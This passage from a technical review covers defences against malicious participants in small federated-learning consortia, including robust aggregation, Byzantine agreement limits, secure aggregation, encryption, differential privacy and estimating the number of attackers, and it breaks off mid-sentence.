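Reference data can also do harm. Their other filter rejects updates that point away from the reference gradient, and at one setting it reduced accuracy on handwriting from 85% to 61% with no attackers. The model had settled at a point that suited the reference data, and the coordinator then rejected the participants' updates, so training stopped.

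### Naming trusted participants in advance

A consortium with no reference data may still be confident that certain members are honest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, assume that the coordinator knows at least two honest participants, but no more than half of all the honest ones. It uses them like this:

1. It reduces each update to a point in the two dimensions along which the updates vary most.
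2. It measures the distances between the trusted participants' points and takes one of the shorter distances as a radius.
3. It links points that lie within this radius of each other into groups, and keeps the group that contains the trusted points or lies closest to them. It drops any member of that group more than three radii from every trusted point.
4. Some honest updates will be isolated. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the trusted group, and the coordinator repeats the grouping to see whether these points connect the isolated updates to it.
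5. It averages the real updates in the final group with equal weights, so a participant gains nothing by exaggerating its number of records.

When 60% of 20 participants were malicious, Zhang and colleagues' method kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 80% under all three attacks. FLTrust kept 79% under one attack but fell to about 20% under ALIE, which shifts every parameter slightly, and to 19% under another that keeps false updates close to honest ones. These two attacks cut FLTrust's accuracy to between 53% and 56% even when only two of the 20 participants were malicious. Its good results from 2020 therefore don't carry over to subtler attacks. Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack that hides its changes outside the two dimensions their method examines. With 60% malicious participants, their method's accuracy under that attack was 94.7%, compared with 76.1% for FLTrust.

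EnCAgg is poorly suited to a small consortium. It assumes two trusted participants who make up at most half of the honest ones, so at least four participants must be honest. Malicious participants can then outnumber the honest ones only in a federation of nine or more. The published settings also require five nearby points to start a group.

A member's good reputation is also a poor guide to the risk of an intruder or a miscoded data feed. If two members are certain to be honest, they could train with only each other. The coordinator in EnCAgg does this when it cannot identify an honest group.

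### Keeping several models

A coordinator can also get past the one-half limit by returning several candidate answers instead of one. If two hospitals send 1 and two send 101, it can return both numbers and be certain that one is right. This is called list-decodable learning, after a technique from error-correcting codes.

*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole models. The coordinator keeps a list of q models. In each round, it picks one model and one participant at random, and the participant trains the model further. The coordinator adds the result to the list and asks every participant to vote for the model with the lowest loss on its own data. It then deletes the model with the fewest votes.

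If at least a fraction γ of participants are honest, q must be at least 1/γ, rounded down. With two honest hospitals out of five, γ is 0.4 and q is 2, so each vote is between three models. If both honest hospitals vote for the same model, it stays on the list, because the three attackers cannot give each of the other two models two votes. With only one honest hospital, the list must hold five models. The coordinator therefore still has to know a lower bound on the honest share.

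Liu, Shan and colleagues tested 35 participants with similar data. When 60% of them were malicious, a network that recognises handwritten characters reached 71% to 73% accuracy under all six attacks, while each of the four ordinary rules fell to 1% or less under at least one attack. The 71% to 73% range is for the best model on the final list, so achieving it depends on someone picking that model.

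The proof also assumes that participants' data come from the same source, but honest hospitals with different patients may prefer different models and split their votes. The convergence theorem requires many participants. For five hospitals, two of them honest, it cannot guarantee a positive probability of success beyond 54 rounds, while the CIFAR-10 experiments ran for at least 2,000.

The consortium can't choose the final model by majority vote, because the attackers are the majority. Each participant instead tests every model on the list with its own data and uses the one it finds acceptable, so two honest hospitals may end up with different models.

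### How far the tests are from a small consortium

| Method | What the coordinator needs | Participants in tests | Largest malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | clean reference data | 30 to 100 | 60% |
| Loss-based clustering | reference data, one honest participant | 10 | 50% |
| FedGreed | reference data, one honest participant | 10 | 80% |
| Filtering plus training by the coordinator | reference data, possibly poor | 450 and 1,000 | 70% |
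| EnCAgg | at least two participants known to be honest | 20 and 50 | 80% |
| LiD-FL | a lower bound on the honest share | 35 | 80% |

None of these experiments used data from separate hospitals or banks. The two with ten participants are the closest in size to a federation of a few institutions. Only one of those two varied the data across participants, and in that experiment strong differences could make the method fail.

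### Letting each hospital decline the model

Each hospital can trust itself more than it trusts the other participants. It can set aside some of its records, train its own model on the rest, and compare that model with the shared one on the records it set aside. If the shared model does worse, the hospital keeps its own. This requires no honest majority, no trusted coordinator and no estimate of the number of attackers. The cancer centres working with Fred Hutch already plan to hold back test records, so they would have the data for this comparison.

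The test protects a hospital from a model that is clearly worse for its patients on average, but small test sets make it imprecise. If a model is right for 12 of the Swiss hospital's 16 test patients, the standard error of its accuracy is about 11 percentage points, so the hospital could easily reject a better model or accept a somewhat worse one. Picking the best from a list of models makes it more likely that the chosen model scored well by luck. A model with a backdoor would also pass the test.

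When the shared model fails a hospital's test, the fault may lie with the hospital or with its partners. If the hospital's own labels are reversed, its local model will do very well on its test records, which are mislabelled in the same way, and the shared model will do very badly. The hospital should therefore check its own data before it blames its partners.

An attacker that spoils the shared model deprives a hospital of the benefit of joining, even if the hospital correctly rejects that model. The local test can detect a bad model, but the hospital still lacks the good one that honest cooperation would have produced.

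## What changes if no coordinator can be trusted?

A hospital that tests the shared model on its own patients' data can reject a bad model even if the coordinator is dishonest. Every other defence described so far needs a coordinator that combines the updates as agreed. Competing banks may not want to give anyone that role, especially a rival.

A robust rule limits what the participants can do, but it doesn't constrain the coordinator that runs it. If the honest updates are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, the trimmed mean stays between 0.97 and 1.2 whatever a fifth hospital sends. A dishonest coordinator can announce −1.1, and no hospital can tell, because each has seen only its own update. The coordinator could also leave out one hospital's update every round, or send that hospital a worse model than the others get. Even an honest coordinator is a single point of failure, as Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues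 (2025) note in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*.

Without a trusted coordinator, the hospitals can use a peer-to-peer design, where each sends its update to all the others and runs the aggregation rule itself. But a dishonest hospital can then send different updates to different hospitals. If the fifth hospital sends −10 to two of the others and 10 to the remaining two, the trimmed mean is 0.97 for the first pair and 1.2 for the second. The models drift apart, and El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) warn in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* that one hospital's gradient may eventually be irrelevant to another's model.

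### Why three hospitals cannot agree

This is the problem in the story of the Byzantine generals. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), reduce it to one sender and several receivers, with two conditions:

- All honest receivers end up with the same value.
- If the sender is honest, that value is the one it sent.

If each hospital takes a turn as sender and both conditions hold every time, all honest hospitals end up with the same list of updates. Each can then compute the trimmed mean itself, with the same κ as with a trusted coordinator.

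Three hospitals cannot meet these conditions with ordinary messages if one of them is dishonest. Suppose hospital A is the sender, and B and C tell each other what they received.

1. A is honest and sends 1 to both. C is dishonest and tells B that A sent 0. B must use 1, because A is honest.
2. A is dishonest and sends 1 to B and 0 to C. C truthfully tells B that it received 0. B has the same messages as before, so it must again use 1.
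3. In this second case, C received 0 from A and hears from B that A sent 1. By the same reasoning, C must use 0. B and C are both honest, but they use different values.

Further messages don't help if the dishonest hospital lies consistently. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often contain errors in this field, and refer readers to a rigorous proof.

The result extends to larger groups. If 3f participants could withstand f attackers, three hospitals could withstand one attacker by each simulating f participants, which the result rules out. Agreement despite f attackers therefore needs at least 3f + 1 participants.

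Accepting nearly equal values doesn't lower this number. Suppose three generals, one of them a traitor, could agree on an attack time to within ten minutes. The commander could then order an attack by sending 1:00 and a retreat by sending 2:00. A lieutenant who got a time near 1:00 would attack, one who got a time near 2:00 would retreat, and one who got a time in between would ask the other lieutenant. This would solve the original problem for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible.

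### Four hospitals and one attacker

A fourth hospital is enough to withstand one attacker. Hospital A sends its value to B, C and D. Each of them tells the other two what it received, then takes the median of the three values it has.

- If A is honest and sends 1 but D lies, B has 1 from A, 1 from C and something else from D. The median is 1, and C gets the same result.
- If A is dishonest, the other three are honest. A may send them 0, 1 and 10, but after the exchange they all have 0, 1 and 10, so they all use 1.

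The hospitals do this for every parameter in a model, which takes more communication than using a coordinator. With a coordinator, four hospitals need eight model-sized messages per training round, four in each direction. Without one, each hospital's update takes nine messages, for a total of 36. Seven hospitals that want to withstand two attackers need another stage of relaying, which raises the total to 1,092 messages, compared with 14 with a coordinator.

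### What digital signatures change

A digital signature is a code that only the sender can produce and anyone can check. With signatures, C can no longer invent a value and attribute it to A. If A signs a 1 for B and a 0 for C, B and C compare messages and find A's signature on both. They then know A is dishonest and can both ignore its update, so three hospitals can withstand one attacker.

Signatures allow participants to agree on what each of them sent, however many are dishonest. The standard protocol, which Dolev and Strong published in 1983, takes f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f dishonest participants, according to the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019). But a useful combined result still requires an honest majority. Katz explains in lecture notes that broadcasting among n participants works for any f below n, but agreeing on a value that reflects the participants' own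 inputs makes sense only when f is below n/2. If three of five hospitals are dishonest, the other two can agree on what all five sent and still not know which updates to trust.

Participants must also know each other's signature keys in advance. *Partial Synchrony for Free* (2024) puts the requirement at 2f + 1 participants with such a cryptographic setup and 3f + 1 without it. Sharing keys is a small obstacle for a consortium, whose members can exchange them when they sign the contract.

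A harder requirement to meet is a known limit on how late a message can be. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) that without such a limit, tolerating f faulty participants requires 3f + 1 in total, even with signatures. Suppose that of three participants, A and B are honest, C is not, and messages between A and B are slow. A cannot wait for B indefinitely, because B might be an attacker who never replies, and B has the same problem with A. C can therefore settle on one value with A and another with B before A and B receive each other's messages. Hospitals could set a generous deadline, such as a day, but they would have to treat an honest hospital that misses it as faulty.

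### Agreeing on a whole model

For a single parameter, a result between the smallest and largest honest values is a reasonable compromise. For a whole model, the strictest version of this idea requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, show that agreeing on each parameter separately does not achieve this. In their example, three honest participants send (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The result could be (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which is within the honest range for each parameter. But it is not a weighted average of the honest updates, because its entries add up to 1/2 and the entries of any such average add up to 1.

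They prove that a result in the convex hull requires

n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1),

where d is the number of parameters, and that this many participants are enough if messages arrive on time. If messages can be arbitrarily late, even approximate agreement needs (d + 2)f + 1.

The proof can be drawn with two parameters. Suppose three hospitals send (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are the corners of a triangle. Any one of them could be the attacker, so the result must be a weighted average of the other two in every case. It would therefore have to lie on all three sides of the triangle, and no point lies on all three.

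With one attacker, a model with a million parameters would need 1,000,002 hospitals, and even a model with 11 parameters would need 13. A trusted coordinator would not lower these numbers, because the proof assumes only that nobody knows who the attacker is.

*Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus* (Xiang and Vaidya, 2016) looks for weaker conditions that need fewer participants. If each parameter only has to be within its own honest range, 3f + 1 participants are enough. Applying the convex-hull condition to every pair of parameters takes as many participants as the full condition, and so does allowing the result to be a fixed distance outside the hull. Allowing a distance that grows with the differences between honest updates reduces the number, but with one attacker and at least three parameters, the paper's result saves only one participant.

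### Staying close to the honest average

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, instead measure how close the result is to the honest average, or centroid. They assume that at most t of the n participants are attackers, where t is below n/3. They average every group of n − t updates and find the smallest ball that contains all these averages. If the ball has radius R, a rule is an α-approximation when its result is always within αR of the honest average.

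For the updates 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 10, with t = 1, the averages of any four updates range from 1.1 to 3.4, so R is 1.15. The centre of the ball, 2.25, always achieves the best possible α, which is 1, but here it is about twice the honest average of 1.1. If the false update were a million instead of 10, the centre would be about 125,000. A low α doesn't guarantee a small error, because an attacker can make R arbitrarily large.

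Cambus and colleagues therefore combine α with a condition on the result.

| Condition on the result | Lower bound on α for any rule | α of a known rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the common update if everyone is honest and sends the same one | 1 | 1 |
| Equals the common update if all honest participants send the same one | 2 | 2 |
| Is within the honest range for every parameter | √(½ · min{⌊(n − t)/t⌋, d}) | 2√min{n, d} |
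| Lies in the convex hull of the honest updates | 2d | 2d, if n > (d + 1)t |

For the third condition, the abstract gives a higher lower bound than the table, but the proof establishes the table's bound. For the convex hull, the last line of the proof gives an upper bound of 2d + 1 instead of 2d.

The third condition is the most useful for a small consortium because its bounds stop growing once the model has more parameters than the federation has members. With four hospitals and one attacker, the best α is between 1.2 and 4 whether the model has a hundred parameters or a billion.

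One rule that meets this condition drops the highest and lowest values, which leaves the range from 1.0 to 1.5 in the example. It then returns 1.3, the midpoint of the overlap between this range and the range of the averages. The result is the same if the false update is a million. The trimmed mean also meets the condition, with the same upper bound on α. Hospitals that can agree on the list of updates therefore have little need for a new rule.

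### Settling for approximate agreement

If messages can be arbitrarily late, exact agreement is impossible even when the only possible failure is one participant crashing. The hospitals can still agree approximately by repeatedly exchanging values and applying a rule after each exchange until their values are close.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that training without a coordinator is equivalent to a problem they call averaging agreement. The honest participants must be able to bring their vectors as close together as they like, while the average of those vectors moves by at most a constant C times the largest initial distance between any two. If message delays have no limit, this is impossible when f of the n participants may be attackers and n is 3f or less. The trimmed mean, combined with a broadcast protocol, works with 3f + 1 participants. Minimum diameter averaging, which averages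 the most compact group of updates, needs 6f + 1. To tolerate one attacker, it therefore needs seven hospitals instead of four.

The trimmed mean's guarantee is weak for four hospitals. Its published C is 4f/√(n − f), which is about 2.3 when n = 4 and f = 1, but C would be at most 1 if everyone somehow adopted the same honest hospital's update. With f still at 1, the formula doesn't fall to 1 until there are 17 participants. The true figure for four hospitals may be much better than 2.3, since the proven limit is only that no method can have a C below 2/3.

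Approximate agreement can also be slow. In tests with ten computers and protection against one attacker, the trimmed-mean method cut the number of updates per second by more than a factor of ten. With similar data at each participant, minimum diameter averaging cut it by at most a factor of 1.7.

A rule that works for a coordinator may also fail when participants apply it repeatedly. In their paper on approximate agreement, Cambus and colleagues prove that participants may never converge if each one picks the most compact group of updates and takes its geometric median. Their own method, which keeps each parameter within the range of the honest participants' values, reached over 78% accuracy in all their tests with ten participants, one of them malicious.

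Some peer-to-peer designs let participants talk only to certain neighbours. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) shows that the number of attackers such a network can tolerate depends on how well connected its honest members are. When everyone is connected, attackers must make up less than a third of participants. The practical rule proposed in the paper has a guarantee only when they make up less than a fifth, so it needs six participants to withstand one attacker. Five hospitals need only ten links to connect every pair, so they have little reason to omit any links.

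### What a ledger can and cannot do

In a basic peer-to-peer design, every member sees every other member's update. Competing banks may dislike this even more than relying on a coordinator. Seeing every update also gives a lone attacker the information it needs to copy an honest update or to hide a false one among the honest ones.

In *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (2025), Akram, Gritti and colleagues replace the coordinator with a public blockchain called Secret Network, a shared record that many computers keep and extend only by agreement. Each participant sends its update encrypted, and the network's computers decrypt it inside a sealed part of the processor. A program there combines the updates with Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. They tested the system on medical data with a neural network that predicts irregular heartbeats.

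A ledger is still subject to the limits on agreement. At least two-thirds of Secret Network's validators, the computers that check new entries, must accept each addition. A consortium that uses the network has to trust the processor's manufacturer and most of the validators instead of one coordinator. If the members ran a similar ledger themselves, they would need four validators to withstand one that is dishonest.

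The program also combines the updates as soon as its list is full, without waiting for slower participants. If five hospitals used a list of three, one attacker could supply a third of the updates in every batch instead of a fifth.

The ledger ensures that everyone uses the same updates, but not that those updates are true. If the fifth hospital sends 0.6, the ledger records 0.6 and the trimmed mean is 0.97, the same as with an honest coordinator. For the same reason, Lamport and colleagues recommended redundant devices for important inputs, such as several radars in a missile defence system. Several radars can track the same missile, but hospitals treat different patients, so one hospital's update cannot replace another's.

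### Attackers tolerated by three to seven participants

The table applies when the result only has to be close to the honest average. The last column also covers the case where participants use signatures but message delays have no known limit.

| Participants n | Trusted coordinator | No coordinator, with signatures and a known delay limit | No coordinator, no signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
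| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With signatures and reliable deadlines, a consortium without a coordinator can tolerate as many attackers as one with a trusted coordinator. Without them, it tolerates one fewer at every size in the table except four, so a consortium of three hospitals cannot tolerate any.

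## Can false updates be filtered if updates are kept secret?

Every aggregation rule described so far requires either a coordinator or all the other members to see each hospital's update. Hospitals have good reason to object, because an update can reveal the patient records used to compute it.

Suppose a hospital trains a simple risk model (a logistic regression) and computes a gradient from a single patient, who is 63, has a blood pressure of 145 and has heart disease. The model puts the risk at 60%, so its error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The gradient contains this error multiplied by each measurement, which gives −25.2 for age and −58 for blood pressure. The entry for the model's constant term is the error itself. Anyone who sees the gradient can divide the other entries by −0.4 to get 63 and 145, and the minus sign of the error shows that the patient has heart disease.

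Training on many patients at once mixes their records, which makes individual records harder, but not always impossible, to recover. *AegisFL* (Chen, Qu and Xu, 2024) cites attacks that reconstructed several images from their average gradient. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) identifies the coordinator as the main concern because it receives every participant's update.

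### Adding up masked numbers

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates without learning any single one. In the version from *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020), each pair of participants shares a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so every masked number is equally likely to be any value below the limit.

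For example, hospitals A, B and C might have updates of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5, written as 8, 10 and 15, with a limit of 1,000. A and B share the number 370, A and C share 615, and B and C share 452.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | + 370 + 615 | 993 |
| B | 10 | − 370 + 452 | 92 |
| C | 15 | − 615 − 452 | 948 |

The numbers sent add up to 2,033, which wraps around to 33, the true sum. The average is therefore 11, or 1.1 on the original scale.

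If C uses a false update of 300 instead of 15, it sends 233 instead of 948. Both numbers look random, so the coordinator can't tell that the update is false and computes an average of 106. Taking the median of the masked numbers would not help, because their order is unrelated to the order of the updates. Secure aggregation hides false updates along with honest ones. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) describes hospital consortia that use secure aggregation as choosing privacy and efficiency over robustness.

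### Why a small group gives little cover

If A and B pool what they know, they can subtract their own updates from the sum to get C's (33 − 8 − 10 = 15). The masks therefore protect a hospital only if at most n − 2 participants collude, which is one in a federation of three. *DHSA* (2022) argues that a scheme for institutions should tolerate as many colluding parties as possible, but no cryptographic scheme that publishes the sum can tolerate more than n − 2. Chen, Qu and Xu call n − 1 colluding participants unrealistic, but they tested 30 participants, so 29 would have to collude. Among three hospitals, only two would have to, and two hospitals may well share an owner or IT supplier.

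A coordinator could instead add up the updates within small groups and filter the group sums, much as bucketing does. *DSFL* (2025) combines group-based secure aggregation with a second server. But outvoting one attacker takes at least three groups, and each group needs at least three members so that one colluding member can't expose another's update. The scheme therefore needs at least nine hospitals to tolerate one attacker and fifteen to tolerate two.

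Six hospitals could form three pairs, but a hospital that colludes with the coordinator would then expose its partner's update. Changing the pairs every round can make this worse. If updates change slowly, a coordinator that has seen A + B, A + C and B + C in different rounds can add the first two sums, subtract the third and halve the result to get A's update.

### Filtering encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a coordinator add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Averaging is easy this way, but the trimmed mean requires sorting, and the encryption has no built-in way to compare two numbers. Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues (2023), in *SABLE*, built a comparison out of additions and multiplications. For each parameter, the procedure is as follows:

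1. The coordinator compares every pair of encrypted values. Each comparison gives an encrypted 1 or 0.
2. It adds these up to get each value's encrypted rank.
3. It converts the rank to an encrypted 1 if the trimmed mean should keep the value and to an encrypted 0 if not, multiplies the value by this number, and adds up the products.
4. The participants decrypt the sum and divide it by n − 2f.

The coordinator never learns which values it dropped. In tests with nine and fifteen participants, the models were about as accurate as those trained with an unencrypted trimmed mean, even though participants rounded each value to between two and four bits.

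The main drawback is slowness. Allouah and colleagues report that one aggregation with nine participants and 713,000 parameters took over two minutes, 110 times as long as encrypted averaging. At this speed, the experiment's 2,000 rounds would take almost three days, but a consortium that needs only 30 rounds would spend about an hour. A smaller consortium would also need less time, since five participants form only ten pairs, compared with 36 for nine.

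Randomly sampling 2f + 1 participants each round cut the time to 39 seconds, but it reduces robustness. With nine participants and two attackers, sampling five raises the trimmed mean's κ from 2/5 to 2.

Choffrut and colleagues assume that the coordinator follows the procedure and that attackers do nothing worse than send false updates. Every participant can decrypt the result, so a hospital that passed its key to the coordinator would expose everyone's updates.

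*AegisFL* avoids this weakness by using two servers. Participants encrypt their models so that only the second server can decrypt them, but send them to the first. The first server multiplies two encrypted models to get their encrypted inner product, and the second decrypts only that number. Lengths work the same way, and together they give the distance between any two models:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2⟨a, b⟩.

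The first server uses such measures to decide how much weight each model gets and averages the encrypted models. The two servers then convert the result so that only the participants can read it.

An inner product of two models with about 100,000 parameters took 34 milliseconds. Five hospitals have ten pairs and five lengths, so all their distances would take about half a second. Accuracy with 30 participants, up to 12 of them malicious, was about the same as without encryption. The method cannot compute a median or trimmed mean, however, and its assumptions are demanding:

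- Everyone trusts an independent centre to hand out the keys.
- The two servers follow the procedure and never share what they know.
- Nobody attacks in the first round, because the servers use its result as a baseline.

A hospital with a miscoded data feed would break the last assumption without meaning to.

Even perfect encryption cannot protect an update that the aggregation rule then publishes. Krum returns one hospital's update unchanged, so every member sees it. The median of three updates reveals one hospital's exact value for each parameter, though not which hospital it came from. The trimmed mean of five updates with f = 1 is safer, since each published number is an average of three values.

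### Proving that an update is not too large

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. A participant can use one to show that the length of its masked update is within an agreed limit. Akram and colleagues note that single-server systems need resource-intensive proofs of this kind, while most others need two servers that do not collude. They consider the overhead of one single-server system too high for practical use.

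A limit on length is also weak protection in a small federation. If honest hospitals send updates as large as 1.5, the limit must be at least 1.5. The fifth hospital can then send −1.5 with a valid proof, which lowers the average from 1.1 to 0.58. A proof that the hospital trained correctly would also constrain the direction of its update.

### How noise gives an attacker room

Encryption protects updates during training, but the finished model may still reveal something about the records behind it. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

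P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that including any one patient's data hardly changes how likely an observer is to see any given outcome. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, including a patient can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely.

If the hospitals don't trust the coordinator, each must add the noise itself. Each hospital caps the length of every record's gradient, averages the gradients, and adds a random amount to each parameter. For a given ε, the noise needed is roughly inversely proportional to the number of records. In the heart-disease data, Switzerland has 30 training records and Cleveland has 199, so Switzerland would need noise more than six times as large. Most rules already discount Switzerland's updates as unusual, and the added noise would make them look even more unusual.

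The noise also makes it easier for an attacker to shift the result. Suppose it changes the four honest updates from 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 to 1.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.7. The changes happen to cancel, so the honest average is still 1.1, but the variance rises from 0.065 to 0.215. The fifth hospital now sends a very low value, and the trimmed mean drops it and the highest value.

| | Without noise | With noise |
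|---|---|---|
| Values that remain | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.4, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Error caused by the attacker | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Largest error that κ = 1/3 allows | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The attacker gains this extra influence without adding any noise of its own. Noise also doesn't replace a robust rule. In Nayak's simulation, plain averaging already had a negligible F1 score under attack, and adding noise lowered it to 0.024.

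### The lower bound on the combined cost

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved how much accuracy the two protections must cost together when nobody trusts the coordinator with private data. If each of n participants holds m records and the model has d parameters, the training error of any method is at least of the order of

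d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G².

The first term is the error from requiring privacy alone, and the last is the error from requiring robustness alone, where G² again measures how much the honest participants differ. The middle term is the extra error from requiring both. It is derived by placing one participant's data among artificial datasets, chosen so that a robust method's output reveals that participant's average. The bound then follows from known limits on how accurately a private method can estimate an average.

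With a suitable aggregation rule, the middle term is f/d times the first, so it hardly matters in a model with many parameters. But with the median, the known upper bound on the middle term is d times larger, or f times the first term.

The paper's own rule, SMEA, considers every group of n − f updates. It measures each group's variance in the direction where the updates vary most, then averages the group where this variance is smallest. Noise spreads over all directions, so it increases the variance in any one direction much less than it increases the total variance.

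This advantage shrinks in a small federation. Four honest updates can differ from their average in at most three independent directions, so the worst direction contains at least a third of the total spread. If one of five hospitals is an attacker, SMEA's published guarantee allows a squared error of 16/9 times the variance in that direction, which is at least 0.59 times the total spread. The trimmed mean has a better guarantee, with a κ of 1/3. SMEA's guarantee can be better only with at least seven participants if one is an attacker, or at least nine if two are.

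SMEA still did well in a small test. With seven participants, three of them malicious, a tiny model with 69 parameters learned to recognise phishing websites. Accuracy was around 80% with ε at 1.14 and 0.32, and around 75% in most cases with ε at 0.19. All three ε values are strong privacy guarantees.

### Noise that cancels out

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) reduces the loss of accuracy with the same trick as the masks above. Each pair of participants shares a stream of random noise, which one adds and the other subtracts. Everyone also adds a smaller amount of independent noise. The shared noise hides each update from the coordinator but cancels in the sum.

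The correlated noise no longer cancels completely if the coordinator drops a participant or an attacker doesn't subtract its share. The privacy part of the error is therefore on the order of (f + 1)d/(n²ε²), compared with d/(nε²) when all the noise is independent. (Here ε measures the privacy of a participant's whole dataset instead of one record.) Ignoring constants, this part of the error is smaller by a factor of n/(f + 1). That factor is about 17 with 100 participants and five attackers, but 2.5 with five hospitals and one attacker, and 1.5 with three hospitals and one attacker.

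The method also needs an aggregation rule that copes with noisy updates. The proposed rule, CAF, repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance and reduces the weight of the updates responsible for it. Experiments compared CAF with older rules in federations of ten honest and up to five malicious participants, in a setting that needs less noise because everyone trusts the coordinator. When attackers swapped labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy on simple images, while the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median reached at most just over 50%. For five attackers among fifteen participants, CAF's published guarantee is no better than the trimmed mean's, so the proofs understate its practical advantage.

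With 100 participants, five of them malicious, and an untrusted coordinator, the full method was as accurate as ordinary private training with a trusted coordinator and no attackers. But ε was between about 28 and 40 in these tests. Even at 28, the definition allows one participant's data to make an outcome more than a trillion times as likely, which is almost no formal guarantee of privacy.

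## Can a consortium know how many members are malicious?

Even a coordinator that sees every update in the clear has to decide how many attackers to guard against. Discussions of "the number of malicious members" tend to mix up three things:

- The actual number, f, is a fact about one training run, although nobody may ever learn it.
- A forecast is a set of probabilities for f before training starts, such as a 5% chance that an intruder controls a given hospital's server.
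- The assumed number, f̂, is a design limit, like the weight limit on a bridge. The members know it because they chose it.

The theorems apply only if the number of malicious members is no larger than the design limit. Farhadkhani and colleagues, for instance, assume that at most f participants are faulty and that nobody knows in advance which ones. Their proof requires neither an exact count nor a probability. Members need the forecast to judge how likely the guarantee is to apply to them.

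Experiments often give the defence the true number of malicious participants. *FedSV* (2025) gave it to Multi-Krum, which maintained high accuracy until about half the participants were malicious, but *FedSV* calls the assumption that this number is known "not realistic, especially for federated learning".

The actual number of malicious members taking part can also change from round to round, because offline members send nothing. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* calculates the risk when members participate at random. Suppose two of six hospitals are malicious, which a rule with f̂ = 2 can withstand. If only four hospitals report, there is a 40% chance that both attackers are among them (6 of the 15 possible groups of four), and then no rule works. If three report, the chance is 20%. Over ten rounds with three hospitals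 reporting in each, the chance that at least one round is unprotected is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

That last figure assumes that each round's participants are drawn independently, and the paper warns that real absences tend to cluster. A hospital that is offline for maintenance today will probably be offline tomorrow. An attacker also has good reason to report when others don't. If both attackers always report, every round with four participants is unprotected.

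### What the updates can reveal about f

Suppose six hospitals agree that honest updates for some parameter never differ by more than 1. The coordinator receives 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 10. These can't all be honest, so f is at least 1. It could be 2, because an attacker might have sent the 1.5. The updates can therefore establish only a minimum for f, not the maximum that the theorems require.

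Without the agreed limit of 1, even that minimum would be zero, since the 10 could be honest.

A detector meant to identify the attackers has the same problem. If an intruder sends exactly what an honest children's hospital would send, any test gives the same result for both, so the chance of catching the intruder equals the chance of falsely accusing the hospital. Changing the detector's threshold raises or lowers both chances together.

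On real data, this kind of false accusation can be permanent. In Malkani's runs on skin-lesion data with no attacker, Multi-Krum had to reject one of the six centres in every round. Centre 3 was honest but ended up with no influence. A consortium that treated rejection as evidence of malice would have been confident that centre 3 was malicious.

### How well detectors do in tests

The learned-weights method of Parsa and colleagues, which gives suspicious participants a weight of zero, can also be used to detect attackers. In one test on handwritten digits, 20 of 200 participants were malicious and combined two kinds of attack, and the data differed strongly between participants. The method classified 94% of the participants correctly, but flagging no one would have been correct for 90%. It found only about 14 of the 20 attackers and wrongly flagged about six honest participants.

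It did much better in easier cases, and made no mistakes against a backdoor attack on colour photographs with the same number of attackers. But before it can estimate f, someone still has to set the minimum number of participants it must exclude.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) monitors the training loss that each participant reports. The coordinator computes the fractional change in that loss since the last round. It flags a participant whose loss jumps or stays almost constant while still high. A flagged participant has less weight over the next few rounds and regains its full weight if nothing else looks wrong.

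Bhaskar and colleagues tested five participants, one of them malicious, which is the right size for a small consortium. The final model recognised 84% of handwritten digits, compared with 41% under plain averaging. However, the attacker's only stated method was misreporting its loss, and plain averaging doesn't use reported losses, so false reports alone cannot explain the 41%. Bhaskar and colleagues do not explain what else the attacker did, and they give no false-alarm rate. A careful attacker could report a smoothly falling loss and send any update it liked, while an honest hospital might see its loss jump after installing a new scanner.

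Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *ASMR*, designed a detector that needs no estimate of f. It has three steps:

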